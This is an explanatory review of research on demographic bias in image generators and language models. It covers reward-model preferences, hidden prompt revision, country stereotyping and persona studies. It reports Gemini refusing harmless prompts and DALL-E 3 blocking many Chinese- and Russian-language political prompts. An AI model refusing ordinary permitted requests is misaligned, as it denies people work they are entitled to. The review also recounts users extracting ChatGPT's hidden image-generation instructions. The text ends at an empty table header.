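Generation takes dozens of steps, and a figure's gender usually becomes fixed well before the last one. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tested how late such a trait can still change. They started a picture with the prompt "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" part-way through. A vision-language model then checked whether the finished picture showed an old person.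 They repeated this with the switch at different steps to measure how likely a new word was to take effect at each one.

Across five models, style, weather and time of day became fixed early, gender and age around the middle, and accessories later. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity stayed changeable longer than gender and age. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 generally fixed traits earlier. Unexpected combinations, such as a female football player or a male cashier, also needed an earlier switch, as would be expected if the picture were already heading towards the default. The method shows how late a stated trait can still override the default, but the default itself may have emerged earlier.

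Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents traits that the prompt leaves out. They generated pictures of "a person", labelled them, and trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. The classifiers predicted gender more accurately from activations after self-attention layers, which let parts of the picture influence each other, than from those after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt.

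Changing the activations gave stronger evidence, because a classifier can find information in a layer even when that information doesn't affect the picture. Assuming the target is an even split, the paper's fairness score before any change corresponds to about 90% of figures having the same gender. Adjusting the activations after cross-attention lowered this to about 76%, and adjusting them after self-attention lowered it to about 56%.

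Zaleska and colleagues infer that the trait originates in the random starting noise. A hint of long hair in one place and lipstick in another could develop into a consistent figure as self-attention connects them. This plausibly explains why one picture shows a woman and the next a man, but not why 90% of pictures show the same gender, because the noise isn't biased towards either. That share depends on how the model has learned to turn noise into images.

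A prompt can also hint at gender without stating it. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model drew only men for an engineer with glasses and a serious expression who is "mentally focusing on a complex design problem", but 85% women for a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile". The method searches for prompts that produce skewed images, so its results show how far wording can move the default but are weak evidence about typical prompts.

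A model's internal activations also differ between figures that appear by default and figures that the prompt asks for. Zaleska and colleagues compared men generated from "a photo of a person" with men generated from "a photo of a man". A classifier could tell the two sets of activations apart 62% of the time, and 71% of the time in the equivalent comparison for women. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Some difference is inevitable because the prompts contain different words, but researchers who study defaults by adding "man" or "woman" to a prompt may be studying a slightly different process.

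Classifiers like these need a separate set of labels for each trait. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) presents a method that describes activations in words. A language model, trained on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's activations to answer questions about the finished picture. One example is the colour of a letter when the prompt doesn't state it.

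They tested the method at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At each step it answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the unfinished picture, and the gap was particularly large at step 6. After step 6, accuracy improved little on layout, lighting and viewpoint but substantially on clothing, hair and colour. Most of this agrees with the prompt-switching results, but Sammani and colleagues found that colour became fixed early. The findings are compatible if the colour is already settled at step 6 but the language model can't yet detect it. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

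The analysis groups apparent age, clothing, hair and expression into one category, so it doesn't show when gender or race becomes readable. Researchers could use the same method to test this by asking, at successive steps, whether the picture of "a doctor" will show a woman, then comparing the answers with the finished pictures.

### What reward models favour

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pictures and gives any new picture a score. The tuning commonly balances a higher score against staying close to the original model. If β sets how strongly the original model holds the new one back, the ideal result gives each picture a probability proportional to

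p(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its original probability and r(x) its score. A smaller β concentrates the output on the highest-scoring pictures and so reduces variety.

If every picture of one group scores higher by an amount Δ, tuning multiplies that group's odds by exp(Δ/β). Raising a 60% white share, roughly that of web images, to the 96% that Balestri found would take a 16-fold increase in the odds, or a score difference of 2.8β. Picking the highest-scoring of several pictures can have a similar effect. If white figures always scored higher, the pick from four pictures would show a white figure 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴).

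Real reward models favour some groups. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) first found starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score, without changing the generator. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the figures that were not white at the start ended up labelled "white". The share was 76.1% with ImageReward, another reward model, and 36.2% with CLIP, which was not trained on preference ratings. White figures overwhelmingly stayed white. Raising the ImageReward score also changed more than 39% of women into men.

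When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, non-white figures mostly stayed non-white. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that, because of the special starting noise, any adjustment would return the picture to the generator's own default. On matched pictures of people from different groups, HPS and ImageReward also ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender more common in the job.

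The experiment has two limits. CLIP's image encoder assigned the race labels and could have mislabeled some images. And because the researchers changed the noise rather than the generator's weights, the results show which way tuning is likely to push a model, but not how far developers have pushed theirs.

Some of these preferences come from human raters. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, found gender and ethnicity biases in human ratings and examined how these biases carry over into reward models trained on those ratings. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that four reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The study used CLIP, from which many of these models were built, as a control, and attributes the pattern to the preference training. ImageReward was less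 affected, possibly because its instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. Preference tuning therefore probably contributes to the unusually attractive faces that Alvero and colleagues found in current systems.

Tuning can reduce variety even when no group scores higher than another. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier studies in which heavy optimisation made a generator produce the same high-scoring picture from different starting noise. Such a model would fill in every unspecified attribute the same way each time, including attributes the raters never considered.

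### Why two systems could differ only on gender

These mechanisms suggest how Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 could both draw almost only white people while Gemini draws mostly women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly men. White people are the largest group in the web collections that researchers have labelled, and HPS and ImageReward, built by different teams, both favour white faces. Companies working independently could therefore arrive at the same racial default.

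The influences on the gender of generated people work against each other. Web images contain slightly more men, aesthetic filtering favours captions that mention women, and ImageReward favours men. Two companies that choose different filters or raters could end up with models that favour opposite genders. But a slight difference would not explain Gemini's results. Women make up roughly 45% of people with a clear label in LAION-400M and 93.7% in Balestri's audit of Gemini. That is an 18-fold increase in the odds, about as large as the increase for race.

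For each of Balestri's four prompts, GPT Image 1.5's odds of drawing a man were between about 75 and 800 times Gemini's, yet ordering the prompts by those odds gives the same order for both systems. If that order comes from similar web text, a later stage could have pushed every prompt towards one gender without changing the order. That stage could be preference tuning, a deliberate correction of the kind Balestri suspects at Google, or a language model that rewrites the prompts.

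The gap could also come from different training images, before any tuning, and Google and OpenAI have not published the data and methods needed to identify the cause. Either company could narrow it down by running the four prompts, without rewriting them, on saved versions of its model from before and after each stage of training. Outside researchers could tune two copies of an open model with different reward models and check whether their gender defaults diverge while their race defaults stay similar.

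## How hidden prompt revision sets or changes the default

The language model that revises a prompt follows a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that users usually can't see. Before any image is made, the model's longer description can specify a trait the user left out.

Urman and colleagues collected thousands of these revised prompts. When they sent "a couple" to Google's Imagen 4, its language model described a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair embracing on a beach at sunset. An image model that follows this description won't draw two men, or a couple at home. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Few photographs on the web probably show such a family, so the mix of ethnicities almost certainly comes from the language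 model and its instructions.

### OpenAI's instructions for DALL-E

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse. It applied whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the share could have gone from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI said it made the change "at the system level" but did not explain how it worked, so it is unclear whether the technique altered the text of the prompt.

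OpenAI was open about rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3, released in October 2023. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts so that it would describe people more diversely. On an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's guidelines, the tuning raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised it to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and they are based on the text of the prompts, so they don't show how much the pictures changed.

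OpenAI did not publish the instructions, but users soon got ChatGPT to repeat them. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, quotes a rule that ChatGPT must state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". He extracted the text himself and thinks such leaks are rarely invented, because language models are good at repeating text they have been given. Conitzer and Leben describe a version from December 2023 that also called for all descents to have "EQUAL probability" and banned the words "various" and "diverse". Its six examples of descents included both "Caucasian" and "White", so a language model that chose evenly among them would have made a third of the people white.

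The rule covered descent and gender but not age or attractiveness, so the image model's defaults for those traits could still apply. By January 2024 the rule was no longer in ChatGPT's instructions. Conitzer and Leben report obvious effects on the pictures, but they show only one picture of basketball players and one of scientists. They don't know why OpenAI removed the rule.

OpenAI's programming interface was still revising prompts in January 2025, when Urman and colleagues used it to obtain the revised prompt for "a family". *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) also found that DALL-E 3's revised prompts often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. The revised prompts sometimes added "diverse", a word that ChatGPT's instructions had banned. The ChatGPT website and the programming interface may therefore have used different instructions,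 in which case an audit of one would not apply to the other.

Naming traits in the prompt also had side effects. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes ruled by tiny potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. A revision meant only to vary race can therefore also change the setting to the one the model defaults to for that group.

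### The two faults in Gemini

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke", Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Gizmodo (2024) reported complaints about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to draw white people.

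In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

A rule that checks only whether the prompt names a race can produce historical errors. "A Nazi soldier" doesn't name one, but the context leaves little doubt about the soldier's race. OpenAI's 2022 technique used this kind of rule. The DALL-E 3 instructions asked for choices "grounded in reality", which left the language model to identify the exceptions. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested for this problem by asking DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of people involved in historical events, with and without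 an added diversity instruction. It left out Gemini because Google had switched the feature off.

Over-cautious refusals are harder to detect, because an audit that counts only finished pictures misses them. They can also be more common for some countries than others. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 prompts about politics, it blocked 72% of Chinese-language prompts about China and 50% of Russian-language prompts about Russia, but under 17% of prompts about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 returned a picture for every prompt.

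Raghavan mentions only "tuning" and doesn't say whether Google retrained a model or had a language model rewrite the prompts. The Gemini pictures are good evidence that a diversity rule can misfire, but we can't be sure that prompt revision produced them.

### How revision treats different countries

The study by Urman and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the most detailed examination of the text the revision step produces. The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and policing. They made a version of each prompt for each of 31 combinations of language and country, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, and native speakers checked the translations. With the originals, this made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers gave all of them to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

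If e(p, m, c) is the embedding of what system m writes for prompt p in context c, and ∅ stands for the English prompt with no country, then the markedness score is

markedness(p, m, c) = 1 − cos[e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c)].

A context's score is the average over all the prompts. The United States scored lowest in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so when a prompt names no country, the language model's text is closest to what it writes for the United States. The United Kingdom had the next lowest scores, at 0.24 to 0.35. Prompts about Finland in Finnish scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries scored slightly lower.

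Not all of the low American score reflects markedness, because a language model words its revisions differently each time, so even two revisions of the same prompt would score above zero. A high score for Finland could come partly from the difference in language, since the Finnish prompts were in Finnish while the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline. GPT-Image-1.5 also returned 52.6% of its revisions in languages other than English, and the researchers had to translate these back before comparing them.

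The flattening score measures whether the language model adds the same few words to prompts on unrelated subjects. For each context, the researchers collected the words that the revisions added, leaving out place names. They gave each word a score that is high when the word is common in that context and rare in the others. The flattening score has two parts:

prevalence = share of the added vocabulary whose score is in the system's top quarter

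spread = share of prompts that gained at least one of the context's ten highest-scoring words

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

Switzerland and Finland scored highest. For Finland, the added words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising, politics or family life. For "a lawyer in Finland", GPT-Image-1.5's language model put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. Prompts about Switzerland gained "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", those about Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi", and those about Egypt "pyramid" and "sphinx". DALL-E 3's revision of "a person doing sports in Egypt" has the person running along the Nile with pyramids in the background. Another revised prompt puts an opposition politician in Australia in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree.

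The score behind these examples is a rough guide. Switzerland and Finland had a low prevalence, between 15% and 22%, but a very high spread, between 77% and 96%. Spread can be high even when each word is uncommon. If ten words each appeared independently in 20% of prompts, 89% of the prompts would contain at least one of them. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the score is a simple average, so one can make up for the other. A context with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.92 scores 0.55, more than one with 0.5 for both. Multiplying the two parts and taking the square root would reverse that order.

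A country's distance from the American default doesn't reliably predict how narrow its portrayal will be. The paper's summary says that non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts are flattened, but the highest flattening scores belong to rich European countries. Romania is among the lowest, along with the United States and Germany, and some Arabic-speaking contexts had high markedness but only moderate flattening. The word lists better support the claim of stereotyping, because readers can judge for themselves whether a word like "pyramids" belongs in a prompt about sport.

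### Testing original and revised prompts side by side

An image model might draw pyramids for Egypt regardless of what the revised prompt contained. To separate the effects of prompt revision and image generation, Urman and colleagues gave the original and revised versions of the same prompts to two open image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. GPT-Image-1.5's language model had written the revisions. Each image model drew both versions with the same settings, so its own biases can't explain a difference between the two sets of pictures. Another model then described the pictures, and the table shows how often four words appeared in the descriptions.

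| Country and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK: "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia: "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

For each of the two models, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with revised prompts, and only one or two became less common. This is strong evidence that revision adds national symbols to pictures that would otherwise lack them.

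India is a partial exception. Both image models already produced stereotyped pictures of India without revision, and the descriptions of those pictures included words such as "bindi", "dhoti" and "curry". Revision added others, such as "marigold" and "rangoli" (a pattern drawn on the floor), but did not significantly raise India's markedness in SDXL. The word "unpaved" went from appearing in the descriptions of 6.7% of SDXL's pictures of India to none, so the revised prompts seem to have replaced some signs of poverty with festive ones.

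The markedness scores from this test are less informative than the word counts. In FLUX.2, the median increase was larger for the United States (0.084) than for Australia, India or the United Kingdom. Revision probably moves every picture away from the baseline just by adding detail. The flattening scores rose in every case, most for the United Kingdom, but some exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers seem to have added the shares here instead of averaging them.

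The test covers only four countries, English prompts and revisions from one system. The researchers chose the revising model themselves. It was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and a larger one might write differently. They later ran a similar test on Switzerland with prompts in German, French and Italian. Revision again introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", in addition to the effect of changing the language. For Finland and Egypt, the evidence that revision causes the stereotypes in the pictures remains indirect. In the commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also distinctive in the revised prompts, but the image models might have added the same details without revision.

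### Generators with a language model built in

Urman and colleagues did not measure gender or race. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) measured both in open generators, some of which use a language model differently. Qwen-Image's language model, for example, reads the prompt together with a system prompt and passes numbers directly to the image model, without writing a new prompt. The system prompt calls for details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and never mentions gender or race.

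The researchers prepared prompts for 256 occupations at four levels of detail. The simplest prompt names only the job ("a botanist"). The second adds one trait ("young botanist"), and the third also adds an activity, such as talking with friends. For the fourth, a language model expanded the job title into a long description. These expansions could easily assign a gender without any instruction to do so. The description of "a cab driver" mentioned "his weathered face", and "a credit analyst" became a woman in her late twenties.

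Eight generators made ten pictures for each of the 1,024 prompts. Four used older text encoders and four used language models. Another model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the researchers scored each set of pictures from 0 for an even split to 1 for the maximum skew. They left out any trait the prompt stated. Ten pictures can't divide evenly among the study's seven ethnic categories, so an ideal generator would still score above 0 on a single prompt.

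On average, the generators with language models were more skewed at every level, and skew rose as prompts became more detailed. The difference between the two groups is small and not entirely consistent. When GPT-4o did the labelling, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.886, higher than the 0.859 of SANA 1.5, which has a language model. The generators also differ in their training data and tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

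Changing only the instructions is a fairer test. The table gives the skew for the prompts that name only a job.

| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fairness instruction for all prompts | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default system prompt, user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

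Removing the system prompt lowered the skew by only 0.014 in Qwen-Image and 0.010 in SANA 1.5, so most of the skew must come from elsewhere in these generators. Across all four levels of detail, SANA 1.5's gender skew rose slightly without the system prompt, from 0.906 to 0.916. Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that system prompts strongly influence the text embeddings and so lead to biased pictures.

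The researchers also had the language model turn its internal numbers back into text, which often contained gendered words that the user had not written. The traits in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because the image model never reads the decoded text, and two outputs that share common stereotypes would often match anyway.

FairPro, the researchers' own remedy, uses the generator's language model to identify stereotypes a prompt might trigger and then write a new system prompt for that request. This lowered the skew by 6% in Qwen-Image and 13% in SANA 1.5, and it did better than the other options in the table. Qwen-Image's score on a general test of how well pictures follow prompts barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.874. Both generators were still much closer to the maximum skew than to an even split.

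A single fairness instruction made both generators slightly worse, which seems to conflict with the large changes rewriting can produce elsewhere. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote prompts about jobs for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The share of people of colour rose from 25.4% to about 55% with three of the four language models, and to 47.5% with the fourth, Llama. Before rewriting, eight sets of four pictures contained no women and four sets contained no men. With Claude's rewrites, every set included the under-represented gender.

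The difference probably comes from what the rewritten text specifies. ChatGPT and Claude often did better in that study because they described visible traits instead of just adding the keyword "diverse". Park and colleagues' rewriting method, by contrast, turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which leaves the doctor's gender and race as open as before. OpenAI's leaked instructions had required "direct terms" for the same traits. A revision can also assign a different trait to each picture. If a user didn't say how many pictures to make, ChatGPT's leaked 2023 instructions told it to write four different prompts for DALL-E 3, so it could make one doctor a woman and the next a man. When an instruction leaves the traits open, that variety still has to come from the image model.

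### What companies disclose about revision now

According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the main language model, such as GPT-5.5, automatically revises prompts sent to the image generation tool "for improved performance". Developers can read the revised version in the "revised_prompt" field. Microsoft also returns the revised prompt to developers who use DALL-E 3 through its Azure service, but does not let them switch off or customise the revision. Microsoft's documentation describes this step for DALL-E 3 requests, which makes it somewhat more likely, but doesn't establish, that Balestri's prompts for GPT Image 1.5, also sent through Azure, reached the image model unchanged.

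Newer systems do more than revise the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and use reasoning to turn "a basic prompt" into a finished image. A search for a profession could supply a gender or a setting, as a revised prompt does, so an auditor would need to see the search results as well as the final text to find where the trait came from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the addition of templates and shared prompts, so another user may have written some of the words that set a default.

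*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes a more open form of revision, in which the user chooses the demographic target and the system records every rewritten prompt. At least one company has become less open. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator in their audit, but around March 2026 xAI stopped returning revised prompts. The field for them still exists but is always empty.

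## What models fill in once a group is named

If a revised prompt mentions pyramids, that explains why an Egyptian runner appears in front of them. But models also add such details when a prompt contains little more than the name of a group, which may be because of selective marking. If people name a group mainly when it is the subject of a picture, the name will appear in training data mostly with pictures of that kind.

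Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of Japanese women, 100 of them in kimonos and 900 in ordinary clothes. If captions give the nationality for 60% of the kimono pictures and 5% of the others, that makes 60 kimono pictures and 45 others. Kimonos then appear in 57% of the pictures captioned "Japanese woman", although only 10% of the women wore one. In general,

odds of a context when the caption names the group = odds in all pictures × (naming rate in that context / naming rate elsewhere).

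When caption writers don't think a woman's race or nationality is worth mentioning, they call her "a woman", whether she is in a kitchen, an office or a car park. A model could therefore learn a wide range of settings for the unmarked group and a narrow range for a marked group, even if people in both groups led equally varied lives.

This is only a hypothesis. The studies below did not count captions this way, and the table of topics that Girrbach and colleagues compiled for LAION-400M doesn't settle it, because it includes people whose captions never named their group. If the hypothesis is right, naming a marked group should bring in heritage and tradition and make the results more alike. Both effects should be weaker when a prompt signals the same group without naming it.

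### Words that set a persona apart

The best-known evidence from text comes from models that are now several generations old. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders and produced 2,700 self-descriptions, or personas.

They then looked for words that were unusually common in one group's personas compared with those of an unmarked group, which was White people for race and men for gender. A simple ratio would be misleading, because a rare word can easily turn up three times as often by luck. The researchers used a weighted log-odds score instead. If a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words written for one group and y₂ times among the n₂ words written for the other, the score is

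δ = log [(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − α)] − log [(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − α)],

where α is an extra count based on how often the word occurs in the other personas, and A is the sum of these extra counts over all words. Dividing by the approximate standard error gives

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)].

The researchers kept words with a z above 1.96. If each group has 10,000 words, α is 5 and A is 5,000, a word that occurs 30 times in one group and 10 times in the other has a z of 2.75 and is kept. A word that occurs 6 times in one group and 2 times in the other has the same ratio, but its z is only 0.94, so it is dropped. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to score above 1.96 in comparisons with both the White personas and the men's personas.

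| Group | Some of the distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, community, braids, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture, beard |
| Latino or Latina | vibrant, passionate, dancing, family, heritage |
| Nonbinary | identity, gender, norms, expectations, societal |

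The words for White people mostly describe colouring, while several other groups get words about culture and heritage, as the hypothesis predicts. Almost none of the words in the table are unflattering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the GPT-4 personas averaged 0.83 and the GPT-3.5 personas 0.93.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still stereotype. "Resilience" and "resilient" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. The words imply a life of hardship, and the researchers cite studies that link the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress and poor health. "Petite" and "delicate" recall an old Western image of Asian women as docile. Using these words in a single persona is not objectionable, but using them repeatedly for one group and not for another is a problem.

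Some of the words may come from attempts to reduce bias. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Singling out women as independent suggests that independence is unexpected in them, just as "male nurse" suggests that nurses are not usually men.

The task probably explains part of the pattern, since someone told to imagine being an Asian woman and describe herself has good reason to mention being Asian. In an earlier study, volunteers who imagined being Black also wrote more stereotyped descriptions than Black volunteers who described themselves. But the models used more words from a list of racial stereotypes than the volunteers did, and the pattern persisted when the models wrote stories instead. Apart from explicit labels, the only words that distinguished stories about the unmarked groups were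 "town" and "shop", which fits the hypothesis that the unmarked group gets ordinary settings. Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and those about women of colour often featured dreams and hard work.

### Naming a group or hinting at it

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on five newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and found many of the same words, including "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for several groups and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas. Personas of men were among the most varied, while nonbinary personas were the least varied and had the most distinguishing words. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to vary less than those of other ethnic groups.

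Their study also comes close to testing the hypothesis, because some prompts identified a group with a label ("a Hispanic woman") and others with only a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"). In all five models, surnames produced fewer distinguishing words than labels did, and the differences between groups shrank. Most strikingly, although all the prompts were in English, when the larger OLMo 2 model was told to "think of" a Hispanic person identified by a label, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in another language. With surnames, the figure was 0.0%.

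This fits the idea that the label itself adds certain contexts. But a surname is also a weaker signal than a label, and the models sometimes misinterpreted it. They treated some surnames common among Black Americans as French and placed one man with such a surname in Paris. If a model didn't treat a persona as Black, the description would naturally contain fewer words associated with Black people.

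Another of their results is harder to dismiss in this way. When the prompt was an interview in which the person stated their race and gender, the models also produced fewer distinguishing words, even though the label was still there. Race is one fact among several in an interview or on a form, but it is almost the whole description in "think of a Hispanic woman". The surrounding text seems to affect how much the models fill in from a label.

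The newest models still add traits that the prompt doesn't mention. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, gave AI companion personas psychological questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness. The submissiveness questionnaire included items such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to." The prompts stated the persona's race but gave no stereotyped traits. Asian men scored as more submissive than White men in all three models tested: Ministral-14B, Qwen 3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men scored as more aggressive than White men, but only in the two open models, Ministral and Qwen. These scores come from personas' answers about themselves, and the personas might behave differently in a long conversation.

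*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) describes a related audit in which Venkit and colleagues found that generated personas of minority groups covered a narrower range of themes than White personas or accounts written by people.

### Nationality in an early image generator

*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1's images for "a front-facing photo of a person" with its images for prompts that added a gender, continent or country. Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 images for each of 136 prompts and measured the similarity between two sets by the average cosine between their CLIP embeddings.

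The pictures of "a person" were most like those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and much less like those of people from Africa or Asia (just over 0.4). Among countries, the United States was closest at 0.77 and Papua New Guinea was furthest at 0.31. The gender result was weaker, with scores of 0.64 for men, 0.59 for women and 0.41 for nonbinary people. The white default has persisted more than the male default since that 2022 model, as most of the people in Balestri's Gemini pictures were women.

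Ghosh and Caliskan also measured how much the pictures for each prompt varied. The variance was between 0.10 and 0.12 for people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and three other rich countries, but below 0.01 for people from Egypt, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea. Wolfe and Caliskan had found that CLIP also measures less variety in real photographs of some groups, but that difference was far smaller than tenfold.

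The researchers discovered by accident that Stable Diffusion sexualises some women. The model replaces pictures that it flags as explicit with black squares, and the squares kept appearing for women from Latin America. The researchers then scored the pictures with a separate detector, which estimates the probability that an image is "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic.

| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
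|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Although the prompts asked for front-facing photos, many pictures of Latin American women emphasised the breasts and hips, while those of American and European women were mostly headshots.

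The paper's title refers to women of colour, but the table supports a narrower claim. American women scored higher than Egyptian, Ethiopian and Japanese women, and the extreme scores were all for Latin American women. The scores are also questionable. The detector splits each picture's probability among five categories, so no two averages should total more than 1, but the "sexy" and "neutral" averages for Colombian women total 1.24. The order of the countries is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

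The hypothesis could explain the order if captions with "Venezuelan woman" often come from pages about beauty pageants or dating, and captions with "Ethiopian woman" often come from travel or news pages. Ghosh and Caliskan did not check this, but anyone with access to the LAION captions could.

### How alike the members of a group look

SDXL, from 2023, also drew some groups with less variety than others. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki used it to make 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups. They calculated each picture's average cosine similarity to all the others in its group. White faces were the least alike and Middle Eastern faces the most alike, with an average of 0.61. In a small sample they inspected, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and brown skin, and the women all appeared to wear traditional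 dress.

The embeddings came from the researchers' own race classifier. Training a classifier to separate races tends to make its embeddings of same-race faces more similar, possibly more so for some races than others. Applying the same measure to photographs of real people from each group would have shown how much of the difference came from the classifier.

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether uniform pictures affect what people believe. American participants looked at six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men, then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Those who saw six bearded men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw a more varied set gave lower ones. Pictures of women with and without head coverings had the same effect. It made no difference whether the researchers described the pictures as AI-generated or as an artist's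 work. Participants answered immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025), looked beyond race to 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, criminal records and poverty. They generated 50 pictures per identity with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the template "a full color, front-facing photo of a person who…". They measured the lightness of skin tones on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). They measured variety as the average perceived colour difference (ΔE) between each face and the average for its prompt. People can barely distinguish facial skin tones that differ by a ΔE of 5 or less.

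| Identity | Lightness, SD 1.5 | Lightness, SDXL | ΔE, SD 1.5 | ΔE, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
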